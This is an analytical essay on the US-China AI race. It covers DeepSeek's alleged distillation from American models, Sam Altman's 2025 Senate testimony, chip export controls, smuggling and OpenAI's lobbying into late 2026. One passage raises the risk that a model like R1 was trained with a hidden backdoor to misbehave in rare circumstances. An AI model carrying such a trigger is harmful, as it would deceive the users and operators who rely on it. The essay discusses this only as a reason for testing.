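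It is still uncertain how much R1 owes to American models. The agencies estimate that the six companies together extracted billions of tokens, a tiny amount compared with the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. But even a small amount could matter, because DeepSeek needed only thousands of worked examples to start R1's training. DeepSeek says that R1-Zero produced these examples and that people and V3 rewrote them. R1-Zero improved at mathematics by being rewarded for correct answers, so that progress is hard to attribute to copying. However, R1-Zero started from V3, and the agencies believe DeepSeek used distillation for V3 too. Distillation probably helped, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

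The accusation is awkward for Altman's argument about compute. If it is true, R1 was cheap partly because someone else had already paid for an expensive model, so expensive models are still needed. But it would also put DeepSeek in the bottom row of the table, where the company with less compute gains and the leader does not, because OpenAI would be paying for some of its competitor's progress.

### "State-controlled", or "not a huge deal"

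OpenAI was harsher about DeepSeek in its proposals to the White House on 13 March 2025, calling the company "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". It warned that Chinese law could require DeepSeek to hand over user data, and that the Communist Party could force it to alter its models to cause harm. Lehane signed the proposals, and the wording is OpenAI's rather than Altman's own.

The argument for this description does not fully support it. DeepSeek came out of a private hedge fund, and a government that can compel a company does not necessarily run it. Even the 2026 advisory, which is critical, alleges only that Beijing was probably aware of the distillation. The warning about data also applies much more to DeepSeek's app than to its downloadable model. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, drew this distinction at the May 2025 Senate hearing, saying that Microsoft barred its employees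 from using the app but could inspect the open model and change it to remove harmful behaviour.

OpenAI's better point is that someone may have trained R1 to misbehave in rare circumstances. Running the model on an American server stops data from flowing to China, but it doesn't rule that out. At the hearing, Altman raised a similar worry about back doors in models trained on technology that the United States does not trust. The risk justifies testing such a model before anyone uses it in a power station, whether or not the Chinese state controls DeepSeek.

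Near the end of that hearing, eight weeks after the filing, Senator Ted Cruz asked the four witnesses how big a deal DeepSeek was. "Not a huge deal," Altman replied. He said DeepSeek had made a good open-source model, that there would be many such models, and that its app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT in downloads. He said it would be bad if the app looked likely to become people's default AI system, but he saw no sign of that. He did not mention state control or distillation. Smith and Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, placed DeepSeek somewhere between a minor and a major development. Michael Intrator of the data centre company CoreWeave called it a "starting gun" for public awareness of Chinese competition.

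Altman's answer and the filing can both be true, since a company can be a small commercial threat and a serious security risk. But Altman was judging DeepSeek by whether it could take ChatGPT's users. Earlier in the hearing, he had argued that a popular product, which improves as people use it, is harder to catch up with than good chips and models. He admitted to "talking my book a little bit". If he is right, OpenAI's safest advantage in 2025 was its users, and compute mattered partly because it let the company serve them.

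### The gap in December 2026

Chinese models have since come closer. By Raschka's calculation, the best Chinese open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public American models. The gap is measured from when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score of 337 on an index that combines many tests. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. The true gap could be wider, because American companies may have stronger models that they have not released.

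Other estimates of the lag differ. Mozilla put it at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Altman says that using a given level of AI becomes ten times cheaper each year. If the same rule holds for training, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by a year, and a delay of 93 days corresponds roughly to a compute advantage of only 1.8 times. Rhodium Group projected a national advantage of seven to twelve times for 2027, which is much larger, though it compares countries rather than individual companies. Chinese developers may be getting more from each chip, concentrating their chips on fewer models or learning from the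 outputs of American models, while American companies may be holding back their best work. Unless this holding back explains most of the difference, extra compute has given American companies a much shorter lead than Altman's rule would predict.

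## Selling AI chips abroad and keeping them from China

Altman already thought the American lead was short when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked the four witnesses whether America or China was winning. Altman answered that American models were the best in the world and that it was hard to say how far ahead they were, "but I would say not a huge amount of time". According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, Senator Eric Schmitt put China two to six months behind on language models and perhaps two years behind on chips, and Senator Cynthia Lummis put the lead at about six months.

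### Building at home and abroad

Altman's remedy was to build more AI infrastructure. He argued in his written testimony that people will use AI more as it improves, and that meeting the demand takes more chips, training data, energy and supercomputers. He had spent the previous day at the first Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which he expected to become the largest AI training facility in the world.

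Altman told Senator Ted Budd that energy mattered most in the long run. He predicted that robots will eventually make chips and network equipment cheaply, but "an electron is an electron", so the cost of AI will converge on the cost of energy. If he is right, denying China chips will matter less over time, and the advantage will pass to whichever country generates more power. Brad Smith of Microsoft warned at the same hearing that China might build power plants faster than anyone else.

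OpenAI for Countries extends the building programme overseas. Altman presented it as a response to governments that had asked for their own AI infrastructure. OpenAI helps a country build data centres and a local ecosystem of start-ups and developers, and in return the country invests in Stargate. Altman wrote that this would support American leadership and create a growing "network effect for democratic AI". The arrangement would also bring OpenAI foreign capital for its American data centres and foreign customers for its models. It only works if Washington lets the partner country have the chips, so OpenAI had a direct stake in the diffusion rule, which companies had to start following a week after the hearing.

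Altman also used the race with China to argue against regulation at home. He told Cruz that a European-style system of prior approval for AI would be "disastrous", two years after he welcomed regulation at another Senate hearing. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi guessed that Altman was mostly representing his business and fitting in with the mood. This is a reason to be cautious about his answers on exports too, because Cruz had opened the hearing by condemning the diffusion rule.

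### The exchange about the diffusion rule

Near the end, Cruz said he was glad that Trump was rescinding the rule and asked what should replace it. He said Nvidia wanted American chips everywhere, even in China, while others wanted to restrict at least the most advanced processors.

"I also was glad to see that rescinded," Altman replied. He agreed there would need to be some constraints, but preferred to think in terms of "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion". He said OpenAI would build its biggest data centres, train its models and do its core research in the United States, and would build inference centres, which run finished models, with partners around the world.

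Altman did not choose between the two views or say whether China should get the chips. Cruz moved on to the next witness without pressing him. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

Earlier in the hearing, Altman had told Senator Andy Kim that "we want the whole world on the US stack", from chips to applications. He probably meant the 78 per cent of the world's people who live outside both China and the United States, because Kim was asking about them. Taken literally, the remark would include China and put Altman on Nvidia's side.

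### Influence through adoption

Altman's case for wide sales is that the United States gains influence when people abroad use its technology. He gave Kim the examples of iPhones and Google's search engine, which people everywhere want, and he thought chips were no less important. Smith said the race would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopts, and he concluded from Huawei's success in 5G mobile networks that the first supplier is hard to displace. Lisa Su of AMD said a lead could grow because more users attract more developers, who improve the technology, which attracts more users. She added that a country that struggles to get American chips will take what is available, which may be Chinese.

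All three had a commercial interest in the export rules. AMD had said that week that new restrictions would cost it $1.5 billion in revenue, according to PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*. But they asked for different things. Su wanted simple rules that allies could easily follow. Smith wanted to keep the security conditions but drop the caps on middle-tier countries, which he said had signaled to 120 nations that they couldn't count on American suppliers. Altman gave the least detail about what the rules should be.

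Selling chips does not guarantee that buyers will run American AI on them. When Kim asked whether a country that builds on American infrastructure is likely to use American applications, Altman said that it "probably does make it marginally more likely". That is a small effect for a policy meant to win the AI race. Altman expects chips and models to become harder to separate as companies design them together. For now they are easy to separate. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips, and a data centre in Brazil can run a Chinese open-weight model on the same hardware. If influence comes from the models people talk to, chip sales do little to increase American influence.

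The argument also assumes that China has chips to sell. David Sacks feared that in five years poorer countries would be running DeepSeek's models on Huawei's hardware. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, which quotes him, predicted that Chinese chipmakers would soon meet domestic demand and compete worldwide. (CSIS is a Washington think tank.)

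This looks premature given the estimates Feith gave the Senate, which put American production in 2026 at no less than 43 times Huawei's. Huawei cannot supply its home market, so it has few chips to spare for Brazil. Smith's comparison with 5G is weaker for AI chips because Huawei had plenty of 5G equipment to sell, but the comparison will become stronger if Chinese factories catch up.

### Chips that leak to China

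Those estimates also show why critics of wide sales worry about leaks. If 2.3 per cent of American production reached China through third countries, it would match Huawei's entire output on the highest estimate, and 0.9 per cent would match it on the lowest.

Anthropic supported the diffusion rule because it wanted to stop what it called "sophisticated smuggling operations", which obtained chips through shell companies in third countries, PBS reported. A cap on each country's purchases is crude, but unlike paperwork, it limits how many chips a country can pass on.

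Smith proposed controlling who runs and uses a data centre instead of how many chips a country buys. He would allow even the most advanced chips to go to a data centre if a trusted operator ran it, met standards for physical security and cybersecurity, and prevented diversion. The operator would have to deny access to the Chinese military, whatever country the data centre was in, and block uses such as designing a biological weapon. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, suggested a similar deal with Malaysia, which would certify that no chips went on to China and open its market to American companies.

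Such checks address the diversion of chips, which a cap misses because a country can divert chips while staying under its limit. However, they work only if someone inspects the data centres. Microsoft would also gain from them, as it is likely to be a trusted operator.

Altman's division between training at home and inference abroad only partly addresses the risk of leaks. It keeps the largest clusters in the United States, so any leak should be smaller. But the same chips can do both jobs, and it is hard to treat inference as less sensitive than training when Altman stated in his written testimony that OpenAI had found how to make a model more intelligent by using more compute when running it.

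An inference centre must also hold a copy of the model's weights. Altman told Senator Tammy Duckworth that OpenAI had given a copy to only one outside partner, the US national laboratories. OpenAI could keep control of the weights abroad by running the centres itself, but each new site would give thieves another place to attack. Altman's first proposal in the 2024 op-ed was to stop such thefts.

The guardrails Altman wanted came slowly. On the day of the hearing, the Commerce Department said Trump would replace the Biden-era rule with a simpler one. That summer, Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* cited two industry sources who said the administration was debating whether to replace it at all. The interim rule, which restricts rentals to Chinese companies and sales to five countries, came in November 2026, eighteen months after Altman's testimony.

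### The tiers OpenAI had asked for

On 13 March 2025, eight weeks before the hearing, OpenAI had proposed that the White House amend the diffusion rule but keep its three tiers. The company wanted to admit more countries to the top tier, taking into account their value as markets for American AI. A country could qualify by committing to use AI in ways that give its citizens more freedom. Countries with a record of letting restricted chips reach China would face tighter conditions in the middle tier, and China and a few states aligned with it would remain shut out. OpenAI also suggested that top-tier countries ban Chinese equipment and models that endanger privacy or security.

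These were the company's requests, and Altman did not repeat them to Cruz. His answer shares their aim of spreading American AI, but in the filing governments must accept conditions before they get the chips, whereas in his argument influence comes after the sale, through adoption.

The two approaches conflict. Governments have little reason to promise anything if they can buy chips freely, but they may look for another supplier if they must promise a great deal. OpenAI's plan would have let Washington ask the United Arab Emirates for something on behalf of its citizens before approving chips for Stargate UAE. At the hearing, two weeks before OpenAI announced that project, Altman spoke of guardrails but did not mention any condition on how a partner government treats its people.

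### Whether controls on China can work

In August 2025, the month the administration approved sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, Altman said his instinct was that export controls on China do not work, CNBC reported. He suggested that the government might restrict the wrong thing, and that China could build its own chip factories or find other workarounds. He also thought China could probably outpace the United States in building capacity to run models.

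If Feith's figures are right, Chinese factories still make too few chips to prove Altman right. Feith favours tight controls and may have chosen low estimates, but Khawam's comparison of the H200 cap with Chinese output also suggests a shortage. Altman did not say how soon the factories would matter, and estimates for 2030 vary widely. But the factories need machines, many of them from Japan and the Netherlands. The Match Act would restrict those machines, and the prospect of Chinese factories is therefore at least as good a reason to do that as to stop restricting chips.

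Chinese developers have complained of chip shortages. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2025 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who worked at CSET, said that revoking the export controls would be a "huge victory" for China (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip exports*).

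Beijing's objections complicate this evidence. They had kept Chinese companies from buying any of the approved H200s by mid-May 2026, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. Most likely, the government will accept some shortage to build a domestic chip industry, even though developers want chips now.

A stronger version of Altman's point about factories is that export controls encourage China to build the industry that will eventually make the controls useless. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. It also doubts that renewed sales could keep China dependent on American technology, because Beijing no longer wants to depend on it. Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* argues that the controls helped American AI companies even if they hastened Chinese independence. If Beijing would have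 sought independence anyway, as Feith believes, the controls harmed the United States less than Altman's argument implies.

Altman's prediction about workarounds has proved more accurate. Chinese companies have smuggled chips, rented them in Malaysia and, according to three US agencies, trained on the outputs of American models. Smuggling on the scale that Feith described is a serious failure of enforcement, but it still left China with far less compute than it could have bought on an open market. The controls have limited how many chips Chinese developers can use, but have not stopped them from coming within about three months of the best public American models. Altman did not say whether by "work" he meant limiting China's chips or keeping its models behind.

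### OpenAI's requests from 2025 to 2026

Altman's doubts contrasted with what his company had told the government. In March 2025 OpenAI said it supported keeping China under "strict export controls". The two positions are compatible, since a person can think a policy is weak and still prefer it to nothing, but OpenAI's requests also became milder. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company asked the White House in October 2025 to loosen some export rules for AI safety testing. Its June 2026 proposal for a federal framework called on the government in a single line to "strengthen export controls", and did not name China.

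OpenAI was more specific about its own supply of computing power. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that in the autumn of 2025 OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to work with Congress on extending a 35 per cent tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres, server makers and parts of the electricity grid. In a 2026 letter, OpenAI urged the government to secure computing power for its own future use, comparing this to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the country's emergency stock of oil. Each request would either raise demand for data centres or lower their cost, whatever happened to exports.

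Meanwhile Congress was moving towards stricter controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export bills in April 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) predicted that the White House and industry would object. Supporters planned to attach new chip restrictions to the defence bill after the November elections and were counting on OpenAI's help.

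On 20 October Politico reported that OpenAI had stopped pressing for strict limits, citing congressional aides and lobbyists who said they knew the company's position directly. According to Stan's account in The Next Web, one aide said that OpenAI had been "with us on this" but that its position was now "a bit more fuzzy". The Next Web had not independently verified the report. The written record only partly supports it, since OpenAI still asked for stronger controls in the June framework, though in very vague terms.

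About three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was backing the push in Congress to limit China's access to AI chips, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*. OpenAI may have changed course, or it may have supported the measures all along without putting much effort into them. In the second case, an aide who wanted help would notice the lack of effort even if the company told reporters it supported the measures. Both press reports are about OpenAI, and neither is good evidence of what Altman himself thinks.

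### Nvidia, the White House and Anthropic

Stan points to OpenAI's ties with Nvidia as a possible reason for its silence. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. In August it agreed to be the only chip supplier at an Ohio data centre that OpenAI will lease, and to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase. These ties give OpenAI good reason not to campaign against Nvidia's sales. The congressional aide told Politico that silence helps Nvidia.

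One of the lobbyists gave a political explanation instead: "There is no appetite to challenge the president at this moment." Trump has built close ties with Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, so the two explanations overlap, but the timing fits the political one better. Altman expressed doubts about controls six months before Nvidia completed its investment. When Bloomberg reported OpenAI's support for the push in Congress, the Nvidia deals were still in place, but the Democrats had won the midterm elections. The scandal over Huang's private life also weakened Nvidia in Washington that month. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) urged legislators to use the moment and accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

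Anthropic supports several of the chip bills, which shows that a company can take Nvidia's money and still do so. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, a large tie, though smaller than OpenAI's. In September 2026 Anthropic left a major technology trade group over the group's efforts to soften the bills. Anthropic's position suits its business, but OpenAI competes with the same Chinese developers, so rivalry with them does not explain why the two companies behaved differently. Anthropic accepted the political risk of supporting the bills before the elections, while OpenAI's support was reported after that risk had fallen.
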